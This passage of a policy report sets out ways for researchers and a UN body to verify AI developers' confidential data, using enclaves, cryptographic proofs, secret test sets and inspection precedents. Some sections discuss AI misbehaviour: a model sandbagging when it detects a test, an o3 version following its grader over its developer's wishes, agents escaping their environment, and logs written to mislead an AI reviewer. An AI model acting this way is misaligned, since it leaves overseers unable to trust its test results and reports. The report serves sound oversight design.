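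The Act also grants vetted access only for research on risks in the EU. A team could use it to study fraud in Ireland, but would need an unusual argument to obtain conversations from Kenya. The rules do not cover a chatbot unless the Commission has designated it or a service it is part of, such as Bing.

Article 40 is even less suited to the capability and incident questions. It covers services that people in the EU use, so it would normally not cover a model that only the developer's staff can use, or a break-in during internal testing.

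### The Five Safes

Statistical offices have for decades let researchers use confidential records, such as tax returns and census forms. Many use the Five Safes, a set of tests that staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s.

| Test | What the office asks | What this would mean for a developer's chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | A defined risk and a written method, with no investigation of individual users |
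| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Training, a signed undertaking and no current work for a rival developer |
| Safe settings | Can anyone take the data away or misuse them? | A secure environment with its own AI tools and no connection to outside models |
| Safe data | Could someone identify a person in the data? | Names removed, and a sample instead of the full logs |
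| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal a secret? | Rates based on enough people, with no quoted conversations |

An office can compensate for a weak safeguard by strengthening others. Chat logs can identify people even without names, so the office needs stricter controls on who uses them and where. A paper based on incident files could reveal an unrepaired software flaw, so the office needs to check it with special care before release. Deleting parts of a model's weights does not make them safe, so researchers should work with them only on the developer's machines.

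Researchers' outputs are also harder to check before release than ordinary statistics. An official can check a table with a simple rule, such as requiring each figure to represent at least ten people. But a study of fraud might need to describe a new trick, and someone has to judge whether the description would help other fraudsters. A developer should not make that decision alone, since it could block an embarrassing result.

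All five tests concern data protection. A project can pass all of them and still produce a wrong answer if the company supplied incomplete data, as happened at Facebook.

### Social Science One and the missing Facebook users

In 2018 Facebook was under pressure over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. That April, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced Social Science One, a programme to give researchers Facebook data on elections and democracy. A small commission of academics would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data existed and choose the research topics. Foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook would have no right to approve the results before publication.

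King and Persily expected to have the main dataset in about two months, but it took twenty. Facebook worried about breaking privacy law and eventually protected the figures with differential privacy. The foundations lost patience in 2019 and threatened to withdraw. In February 2020 researchers finally received data on about 38 million web links, including how many people had viewed and shared each one.

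In August 2021 Facebook published a separate report on the most widely viewed content in the United States. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the report with the dataset and found that the numbers did not match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings the company could not infer from their activity. Researchers had spent a year and a half studying only the more politically active half of users without knowing it.

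Facebook called this a technical error, and there is no good evidence that it was deliberate. But the researchers could not have noticed it from the dataset alone. Giglietto found it only because Facebook happened to publish another figure.

Newer arrangements have similar gaps. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the platforms' research tools left out about half of what Instagram showed users in its Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. The DSA rules require companies to explain their data but do not require anyone to test whether the data are complete.

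Anyone who receives data from AI developers needs to be able to check it against another source. The simplest is published totals, such as the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT search, which OpenAI has to report. Users can also donate copies of their chats, which researchers can look for in the company's data.

Researchers could also open test accounts and check that they all appear in the data inside the secure environment. If a company left out 5 per cent of users at random, the chance that 100 test accounts would all appear would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. But Facebook's omission was not random, and 100 accounts that followed political pages might all have been present. The test accounts would therefore have to differ in language, device and habits, and the developer should not know which ones they are. Attackers can also plant conversations to extract private information,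 so an independent body should approve the plan and keep the list of accounts.

### What developers offer researchers

Harrington and Vermeulen examined the programmes of six AI companies in 2024. Some offered researchers free or cheaper use of their models, and some invited outsiders to test models before release. None gave access to training data or shared information about usage trends. Because the companies chose the researchers, they could favour projects that suited their own priorities or posed little commercial threat.

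Developers have since become more open about usage. OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use in 2025, and Anthropic let outside researchers design studies of Claude conversations in its August 2026 pilot. But the developer still chooses the projects and controls the data, and it can end the programme at any time.

Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers create a programme in which an independent body would choose the projects, vet the researchers and settle disputes over access. Developers could not then reject a team for fear of an unwelcome result. One application form and one set of security rules could serve every developer.

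Experience with Article 40 is a serious argument against using a mediator. An independent regulator has approved almost nothing in its first year, while Anthropic's voluntary pilot has already produced results. A mediator could avoid some of the delay by approving standard types of study in advance, such as those that need a monthly fraud rate but no transcripts. It would then only have to check the team and the country. The mediator would also need a legal power to demand data, or a contract with each developer, because otherwise developers could ignore its decisions.

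Some research requires only a public model and permission to test it. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with fraud has to ask it for that help, which may break the terms of service. The company could then close the researcher's account or sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows rules on reporting flaws, or suspend researchers' accounts for it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers might still be deterred despite the protections then on offer.

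A criminal could falsely claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that developers could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. X's plan from July is a partial precedent. According to *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026), X promised to state in its terms that eligible researchers may use automated tools to collect public data. AI developers could add a similar sentence on safety testing to their terms. This would help researchers find out what a public model can be made to do, but not how often users make it do that.

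### Projects the UN Panel could endorse

The UN Panel has no research budget and its mandate is limited to existing research, so it would find it hard to commission studies. But it could point out unanswered questions in its reviews, and if other researchers published studies on them, those studies would fall within its mandate.

The Panel could therefore have a working group write a protocol that sets out the exact question, the definitions and the checks for completeness. National research funders could pay teams to carry it out. The Panel could also write to the authority that vets the researchers, explaining why the evidence is needed. The letter would not bind the Irish regulator, but it might help a team show that its request is necessary and proportionate.

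A shared protocol would make results from different developers comparable. It would also save work, since Article 40 requires a separate application for each platform. The Panel should endorse the protocol but let others choose the team. Panel members should not help assess studies they took part in.

Bruns notes that researchers outside the EU can apply under Article 40. The Commission also objected when X tried to restrict public data to researchers in the EU, according to *Datenzugang ist kein Plattformprivileg, sondern ein Recht*. In practice, a university in a poorer country may have no data protection officer or certified security system, and the Irish regulator reads applications only in English or Irish. Even viewing personal data on a screen in Nairobi counts as a transfer out of the EU.

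A partnership with a European university would overcome some of these obstacles, but the European partner might then take over the project. Alternatively, the researchers in Nairobi could write their analysis software using invented conversations. Staff at the secure environment would then run it on the real ones and return only the checked results. The Panel could make local leadership a condition of its endorsement, and funders could cover travel and legal costs.

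### Measuring fraud in Kenya

Suppose a developer has 10 million conversations from Kenya in one month, and its classifier flags 11,000 of them as attempts to get help committing mobile-money fraud. The developer could publish a rate of 110 per 100,000, and a vetted team can find out how far that is from the true rate.

Inside the secure environment, the team reads a random sample of 500 flagged conversations and finds that 45 really involve fraud. That is 9 per cent, so the 11,000 flagged conversations probably contain about 990 real cases. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between about 710 and 1,270. The corrected rate is 7 to 13 per 100,000, roughly a tenth of the developer's figure.

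The classifier will also have missed some cases. If 1 in every 10,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case, the researchers would have to read about 30,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. It is more practical to write 200 realistic requests for help with fraud, in Swahili and the mixed slang that many young Kenyans use, and run the classifier on them. If it catches 120, or 60 per cent, the team can divide 990 by 0.6 for an estimate of 1,650 cases. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the invented requests resemble real ones, so people who know the local scams should write them.

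The Panel could cite the published rate without seeing any conversations. For now, the team would need the developer's consent, because Article 40 does not cover risks in Kenya. Kenya could pass a similar law, but a developer might prefer to withdraw from a small market than comply. The African Union could draft common rules for its members, whose combined market would be much harder to leave.

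## Checking a claim without receiving the data

Vetted researchers have to see a developer's data to study it. Several newer methods remove that step. The developer and an evaluator agree on a calculation, and a computer performs it on their confidential data and outputs only the result.

Usually the developer will not hand over its model's weights and the evaluator will not hand over its test, which Bucknall and colleagues call the problem of mutual privacy. A developer that knew the questions could train its next model to answer them or, in a test for dangerous abilities, to fail them. It could also train on the questions by accident, if they got into its logs and from there into its training data. Some questions are themselves dangerous because they describe steps towards a weapon.

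Today evaluators mostly send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. This is why OpenAI's o3 model took the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, rather than the fully secret one. Evaluators almost never receive a frontier model's weights so that they can run the tests themselves.

### Commitments

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. To commit to a test, the evaluator adds a long random number to the file, computes the hash and sends only the hash to the developer. The random number stops the developer from guessing a question and checking the guess against the hash. If the evaluator and developer later disagree, a neutral person can open the file, compute the hash again and compare it with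 the original.

A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the commitment. The check takes almost no computation, and both sides need to trust only the hash function. However, the hash does not show what is in the file, so a developer could commit to a weaker model than its best one.

Developers can also commit to a calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer hashes all the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and the customer then asks to see a few of them. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system needed 388 seconds to prove a full run of a model with 7 billion weights. However, each check reveals some of the model's real weights and covers only a small part of the calculation.

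### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave lets two parties combine their secrets on one machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages so that anyone can verify they came from genuine hardware. Each time the enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so the company running the computer cannot read it.

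Through remote attestation, each party checks from a distance what the enclave is running:

1. The enclave hashes each layer of its software as it loads, from the operating system to the test program.
2. Each party sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the random number.
4. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it approved, and sends its encrypted secret only if they match.

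Attestation proves which software is running, but that software could still leak data. If the evaluator approves a program with a hidden flaw, the program might copy the questions to the developer. Ideally all the code would be public, but a developer's code for running its model is often a trade secret too. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out parts of the code if a checking tool confirms that those parts use only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

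In tests of the chip, an enclave slowed the computation by less than 5 per cent, but these tests were not a full evaluation. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe it will not conspire with the company running the computer.

### Two pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, ran the first pilot in 2024 with staff of the British AI safety institute and Anthropic. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset in place of confidential material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the institute and Anthropic spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

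In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary model. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

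The second half of that statement depends partly on trust in Google. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work there, disclose three gaps:

- Some of Google's code in the enclave remained secret, and the checking tool could not cover all of it.
- Outsiders could read the source code of the operating system but could not rebuild the exact version in use.
- Google's own service verified and signed the attestation report.

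Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so AVERI had to rely on the company it was hiding its questions from. AVERI knew about the secret code and accepted it. A UN body should ask for a cloud provider with no stake in the result and check the chip's signature itself.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score. The public learned that the method works, but nothing about Gemini's safety. A UN body would have to decide in advance who receives the result.

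The pilot needed only one AI chip, but the largest models need many. Linking enclaves creates new risks, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that tested an open model, Llama 3.1. The system would publish signed results in a public register, where users could check whether the model they are using is the one that passed. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that could inform voluntary standards.

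### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. Each party splits its secret into random-looking parts and gives them to different computers, which calculate with the parts without reassembling any secret.

For example, developers A, B and C have had 4, 0 and 7 serious incidents and want to publish only the total. Each splits its number into three parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Only the last two digits of any sum count, so A can split its 4 into 31, 52 and 21, which add up to 104.

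| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 31 | 52 | 21 | 4 |
| Developer B | 67 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| Developer C | 45 | 80 | 82 | 7 |
| Sum of column | 43 | 44 | 24 | 11 |

Each developer publishes the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 111, so the total is 11, and nobody has seen anyone else's number. However, A and B could work out C's number by pooling what they know, and any of the three could have lied about its own.

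Running a language model this way is far harder, because it takes billions of such steps and the computers have to exchange data throughout. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use this method or a related one, homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted data. The largest model any of them ran had about 13 billion weights. For a model with 70 billion, the paper projects minutes to hours of computing per token (a word or part of a word).

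At one minute per token, generating 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about ten weeks. 55 of the 62 systems assume that everyone follows the protocol and at most tries to see the others' data, which is a poor assumption about a developer that wants a particular result. For now, multi-party computation is suitable for adding up incident counts but not for testing frontier models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

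A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here, the statement is that a model with a particular commitment gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. The developer runs the model and commits to all the intermediate numbers. It must then show, at randomly chosen points, that these numbers satisfy the equations that define the model. A false record would almost certainly fail this check.

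These proofs have become much cheaper. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, produced proofs for complete answers from an open model with 32 billion weights. Each proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The computing for a request of 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents, so 500 test items of that length would cost about $32. The chance that a false proof would pass is about 1 in 10^31.

Sable isn't fully zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Its proofs also apply to a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, whose most likely next token matched the original's only 86 per cent of the time. The proofs would therefore describe what customers get only if the developer served the converted version.

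Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, who developed a rival system, it has proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, though by default each proof covers a single token. FlashProve can serve only a limited number of batches before it must stop to protect the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit by masking the weights with new random numbers in every proof.

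A zero-knowledge proof keeps the model's weights secret, but it doesn't keep the test secret from the developer, who runs the model and therefore sees every question. An evaluator could use each question only once, but good questions are expensive to write.

### AI reviewers

Sometimes the confidential information is a large set of documents, and answering a question about them requires judgement. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the documents inside an enclave and outputs only an answer in an agreed form.

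The enclave alone is not enough, because someone could ask the reviewer to repeat what it has read. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, trained a model to resist such requests and added a monitor that rewrites answers that paraphrase a secret. Very little leaked in their tests, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points. They did not consider attacks on the enclave hardware, and they let the data's owner define what is sensitive. A developer could use this to hide embarrassing facts, so the UN body would have to agree on the definition first.

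A reviewer could read all of a developer's incident files and answer three fixed questions about each: did an AI agent leave its permitted environment, did it affect anyone outside the company, and has the developer fixed the cause? Only the totals would leave the enclave. The UN body and the developer would both have to accept the reviewer, so it would probably need to be an open-weight model that each can test beforehand.

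They would also have to trust the AI reviewer's judgement, which is the weakest part of the method. The AI that METR used to analyse OpenAI's transcripts was too trusting, and agents that try to hide what they did might write text that misleads a reviewer. People should therefore reread a random sample of the files on the developer's premises. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think an AI system trusted by both sides could check complicated claims that are otherwise hard to verify, but only if the technology develops favourably.

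### Five hundred secret questions

Of these methods, only enclaves can now keep both a large model and a test secret at a reasonable cost. In the capability question, a UN body might want to know whether a developer's unreleased model can correctly answer at least half of 500 secret test questions on how to break into company networks. A program can mark each answer.

1. The UN body sends the developer a hash of the test, and the developer sends back a hash of the weights.
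2. Both sides read and approve the marking program.
3. Each side checks the enclave's attestation and sends in its secret.
4. The program computes both hashes again and stops if either is different.
5. The model answers the questions, the program releases the number of correct answers, and the enclave erases everything else.

The result can be any whole number from 0 to 500, so it has 501 possible values. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so the result reveals at most log₂ 501 bits, or about 9. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 trillion bits, and nobody could reconstruct it from 9. The score may still be a trade secret. If the program released only "pass" or "fail", it would reveal one bit, but that might be the information the developer most wants to keep secret.

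If the model gets 300 questions right, its score is 60 per cent. The 500 questions are a sample of all the questions the UN body could have asked, so the score has a margin of error. The 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. The model's success rate on such questions is therefore probably between 55.7 and 64.3 per cent, which is clearly above the threshold of 50. With a threshold of 58, the test would not settle the matter.

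| Questions | Most the score can reveal | Margin at a score of 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 bits | 9.6 points |
| 500 | 9.0 bits | 4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 11.0 bits | 2.1 points |

Using four times as many questions halves the margin and reveals only two more bits. The main cost is writing the questions.

Repeated tests reveal more. If the UN body removes question 17, runs the test again and sees the score fall from 300 to 299, it knows that the model answered question 17 correctly (assuming the model gives the same answers each time). With one extra run per question, it could learn exactly which attacks the model can perform, which is far more sensitive than a total. Testing well-chosen groups of questions would take fewer runs, but still at least 56, because each run reveals at most 9 of the 500 bits needed to record which answers are correct.

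If the developer sees the scores, it could also exploit repeated testing by altering the model slightly each time and keeping the changes that lower the score. Ten scores could give it up to 90 bits of information about the test.

The marking program should therefore accept only the full set of questions and stop after an agreed number of runs. The UN body should also replace questions regularly. Adding a little noise to each score, as in differential privacy, would make subtraction less reliable.

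Written questions also test only indirectly whether an AI could carry out a real break-in. A direct test would require an AI agent to attack a mock network that runs entirely inside enclaves. Otherwise, the developer could learn what the test contains from the agent's traffic.

### Testing the right model

The hash shows which weights were tested, but the developer could sell or use different ones. For a released model, outsiders could send ordinary requests and ask for zero-knowledge proofs that the answers came from the tested weights. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to particular weights, according to the *AViD Workshop 2026*. The proofs would not show whether the developer had since changed a safety filter or given the model new tools, so the developer should commit to those settings as well as the weights. Outsiders don't send requests to an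 internal model, so an inspector would have to collect its outputs at the company.

A harder problem is that the developer chooses what to submit. According to MINT Research, before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the best result. In a test for danger, a developer would want the lowest score. If it tested 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 60 per cent, on new questions each time, the lowest score would typically be about 56 per cent. Registering every run before it starts would prevent this.

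No test of a submitted model can rule out a stronger one elsewhere in the company. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a record of what their chips do. Inspectors would rerun some of the recorded work and check whether the unexplained chip time was enough to train another large model. This would be much more intrusive than testing the submitted model, and inspectors would have to rerun the work on computers that both sides trust.

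Even within one training run, test results depend on when the snapshot was taken. Apollo tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 and found that in one scenario a late version followed its grader rather than its developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier one. Apollo also warns that bad tendencies may appear during training but no longer be visible in the final version.

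A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. If it could answer 60 per cent of the questions but failed half of those on purpose, it would score 30 per cent, and the margin of error would not reflect the difference. Secret questions prevent memorisation but not this behaviour. To counter it, evaluators could send the enclave a program that trains the model further before the test. This would give them some of the benefits of white-box access without a copy of the weights, but the developer would have to approve the program, and training costs more than asking questions.

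The hardware could also fail. Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier enclaves by timing their operations or interfering with the chip. NVIDIA does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The developer will want the machine in its own building because it cannot take back stolen weights, whereas the UN body can replace a stolen test. But housing the machine would also give the developer the best opportunity to tamper with it and forge a result. The UN body should therefore supply or randomly select the machine and have someone watch it during the test.

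### Usage, incidents and safety culture

Enclaves suit the usage question well. The UN body could supply its own classifier for mobile-money fraud, the developer would load a month of Kenyan conversations, and the enclave would release only the rate of flagged conversations. The body would not depend on the developer's classifier, and no person would read the chats. OpenMined has already used its software with the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). The developer could still leave conversations out, so the body would also need test accounts or published totals to check for omissions.

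These methods are less useful for the incident question. An AI reviewer can count the incidents in a developer's files, but not those the developer never detected or recorded. Commitments could at least make it harder to remove records later. If a developer sent the UN body a hash of its complete agent logs every night, investigators could check months afterwards that nobody had deleted or rewritten anything. METR could have used such hashes to check whether its set of transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in was complete, without OpenAI having shown anyone the logs beforehand.

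No calculation can establish whether a company takes safety seriously, so audits like those Brundage and colleagues propose would still be necessary. An enclave can confirm that a memo existed on a certain date, but someone has to ask the staff whether anyone acted on it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective here, and both require people whom employees and developers trust.

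## How other international bodies handle confidential information

Someone has to enter a developer's offices to read files and question staff. International inspectors have done this in private industry for decades, and some UN agencies also deal with companies directly.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary chemical plants to check that its 193 member states do not make chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, hosts a hub for data on the largest commercial banks. The World Health Organization (WHO) signs contracts with vaccine makers under its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

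| | OPCW | IAEA | Bank data hub | WHO framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies | States, using company data | States, using plant operators' data | National supervisors, using bank data | Companies |
| Legal duty | Treaty and national law | Safeguards agreement with each state | National banking law, and an agreement among supervisors | Contract |
| Who sees it | Staff who need it; member states see declarations | Staff who need it; the agency's board sees some of it | Supervisors that contribute data | Mainly the WHO |
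| Classification | Three levels | Internal levels | Data on single banks kept apart from totals | None of note |
| What is public | General findings | A yearly statement of conclusions | Almost nothing | What each company has promised |
| After a breach | Investigation, discipline, possible loss of immunity | Similar | National secrecy laws | Arbitration |

### Who has to supply the information

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cannot give orders to companies. Instead, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass laws that make companies report on certain chemicals. A national authority then sends the results to the OPCW. Britain's annual declaration to the OPCW includes figures from industry, universities and government bodies, and is due within 90 days of the end of the year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on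 the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

Private ownership is not an obstacle in itself, because the company answers to its state and the state answers to the OPCW. The weak point is national law. Twenty-eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 131 states have comprehensive legislation, but 62 have only partial legislation or none, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

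The IAEA also works through states. It reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency introduced the protocol in 1997, after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

The bank data hub shows that states can pool companies' confidential information without a treaty. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, supervisors could not see how much the big banks had lent to one another across borders. Since 2013, national supervisors have sent the hub data on the exposures of roughly 30 of the world's largest banks, using a common template. The hub's analysts combine the figures and send reports only to the supervisors that contribute data.

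This is the closest precedent for counting AI incidents. The European Commission, California and the AI safety institutes could contribute the data, and a UN body could run the hub or receive its totals. However, bank supervisors could already demand data from banks and had long experience of protecting it, while few countries have an authority that can demand anything from an AI developer. Supervisors have also restricted what the International Monetary Fund can see, and a UN panel of outside experts should expect no more access than the Fund gets.

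The WHO deals with companies directly. Its network of laboratories collects influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a manufacturer that wants samples must sign a contract. Vaccine makers choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic, or reserving that much for the WHO at affordable prices. More than a dozen manufacturers have signed since the framework began in 2011. There has been no influenza pandemic since then, so nobody knows whether they would keep their commitments.

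The WHO's contracts with vaccine makers bring it products and money, but little confidential information. Vaccine makers sign them because they need the virus samples they get in return. A UN body monitoring AI has nothing to offer that developers need as badly.

### Classification and need to know

OPCW (2017) sets out three levels of classification, based on how much damage a leak would do. A body that monitors AI could use the same levels:

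| Level | Damage from a leak | Examples at the OPCW | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on inspections | Incident counts by severity |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production | Test results with their conditions |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Chemical samples, process diagrams, customer lists | Agents' logs, training methods |

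A state that gives the OPCW a document chooses its classification level. The state must not use classification to hide a violation, but it has more control over what the OPCW releases than drug companies have over what the European Medicines Agency publishes. Even unclassified information stays inside the OPCW until someone with the authority clears it for release.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that better estimates of AI risk will depend partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure".

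Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, whatever its classification level, and each job description specifies how much access the job needs. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see information about that state. A UN body could give developers the same notice, so that they could point out if a proposed reader had recently worked for a rival.

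OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Inspectors may not record unrelated information that they come across by chance. The most sensitive papers can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors read them. Similarly, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. Nuclear operators have accepted this arrangement for half a century, so an AI developer would find it hard to argue that letting inspectors read agents' logs in its offices is unworkable.

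The IAEA publishes conclusions about countries, so the public learns little about individual plants. For 2024, it could draw conclusions for 175 of 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had an older type of agreement for states with very little nuclear material, which limits what the agency can check. Reporting by country would protect AI developers less well, because any finding about a country with only one developer would be about that developer.

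### Managed access

Managed access is inspection arranged so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. The most detailed rules are those for the OPCW's "challenge inspections", in which one state asks for an inspection of a site in another state that it suspects of breaking the convention. The site can be any facility, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the procedure:

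1. The OPCW tells the inspected state which site it will visit at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. The state and the inspectors agree on the boundary of the site. If they can't agree, the state's proposed boundary applies after 72 hours of talks at the site.
4. The state lets the inspectors in no later than 108 hours after they landed.
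5. The state and the inspectors negotiate which rooms and records the inspectors may see.

During the visit, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to testing for particular chemicals, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the plant's products. It can also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them.

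A state that hides something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden item is unrelated to their suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. Voluntary agreements with AI developers usually don't impose this duty. A developer that blacks out part of a log should have to show in another way that the missing part does not matter.

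Under the IAEA's additional protocol, the agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the arrangements must still let the agency establish that there are no undeclared nuclear activities.

Routine visits are less tense. According to a guide from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, plant staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the site, its safety measures and its confidentiality rules. The inspectors can then ask questions and look at records.

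Random selection would also work well for AI incidents. Suppose a developer has 200 files on agents that misbehaved and says that none of the cases was serious. If ten were serious and inspectors opened 40 files at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The developer could not predict which files they would open. But if only one case was serious, the chance of finding it would be 20 per cent, so a developer with a single terrible incident might risk hiding it.

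### Scale and compliance

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025 (OPCW, 2026). Of these, 130 were at plants that make none of the chemicals on the convention's lists but could be adapted to do so. The organisation plans 241 inspections in 2027, though it warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing even the 210 planned for 2026. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most go years without a visit. The nuclear regime is larger, with the IAEA carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

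These routine inspections mostly cover what states have declared. The convention's main tool for finding what they have not declared is the challenge inspection. No state had requested one by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). A government that requests one publicly accuses another, and may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. States have preferred missions that the OPCW improvises for each case. The OPCW's staff cannot investigate a state on their own initiative.

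Powerful states have also limited inspections on their own territory. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

Inspectors can detect that a government is lying years before they can establish the truth, as happened in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but the OPCW reported repeatedly that the declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. Its experts could investigate properly only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. They visited 19 sites and interviewed people who had worked on the weapons, and the OPCW confirmed in November 2025 that Syria had deliberately left out important parts of its programme.

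Access can also end suddenly. IAEA (2025) states that the agency stopped its verification work in Iran when attacks on the country began in June 2025. By November its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but IAEA (2025) still called the status of Iran's enriched uranium an urgent question. Iranian officials had accused the agency of passing information to Israel but have not proved it.

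### Spies and leaks

The fear that inspectors will spy is reasonable. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and continued to pay them. Because Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM also accepted help from national intelligence services, including equipment to intercept Iraqi communications.

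Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this work to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for its own purposes. According to The Washington Post, US intelligence had also hidden its own equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the commission. The inspectors had already left Iraq shortly before the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned. The Security Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors were on the UN's payroll, and they did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

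A UN body inspecting AI developers would also be tempted to borrow experts from governments, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them work for the American and British governments or for the developers. But a Chinese developer would then have good reason to suspect that its secrets would reach the American government, and an American developer would worry about experts lent by China. The UN should therefore employ and pay the inspectors itself. It should accept tips from intelligence services but give them nothing in return.

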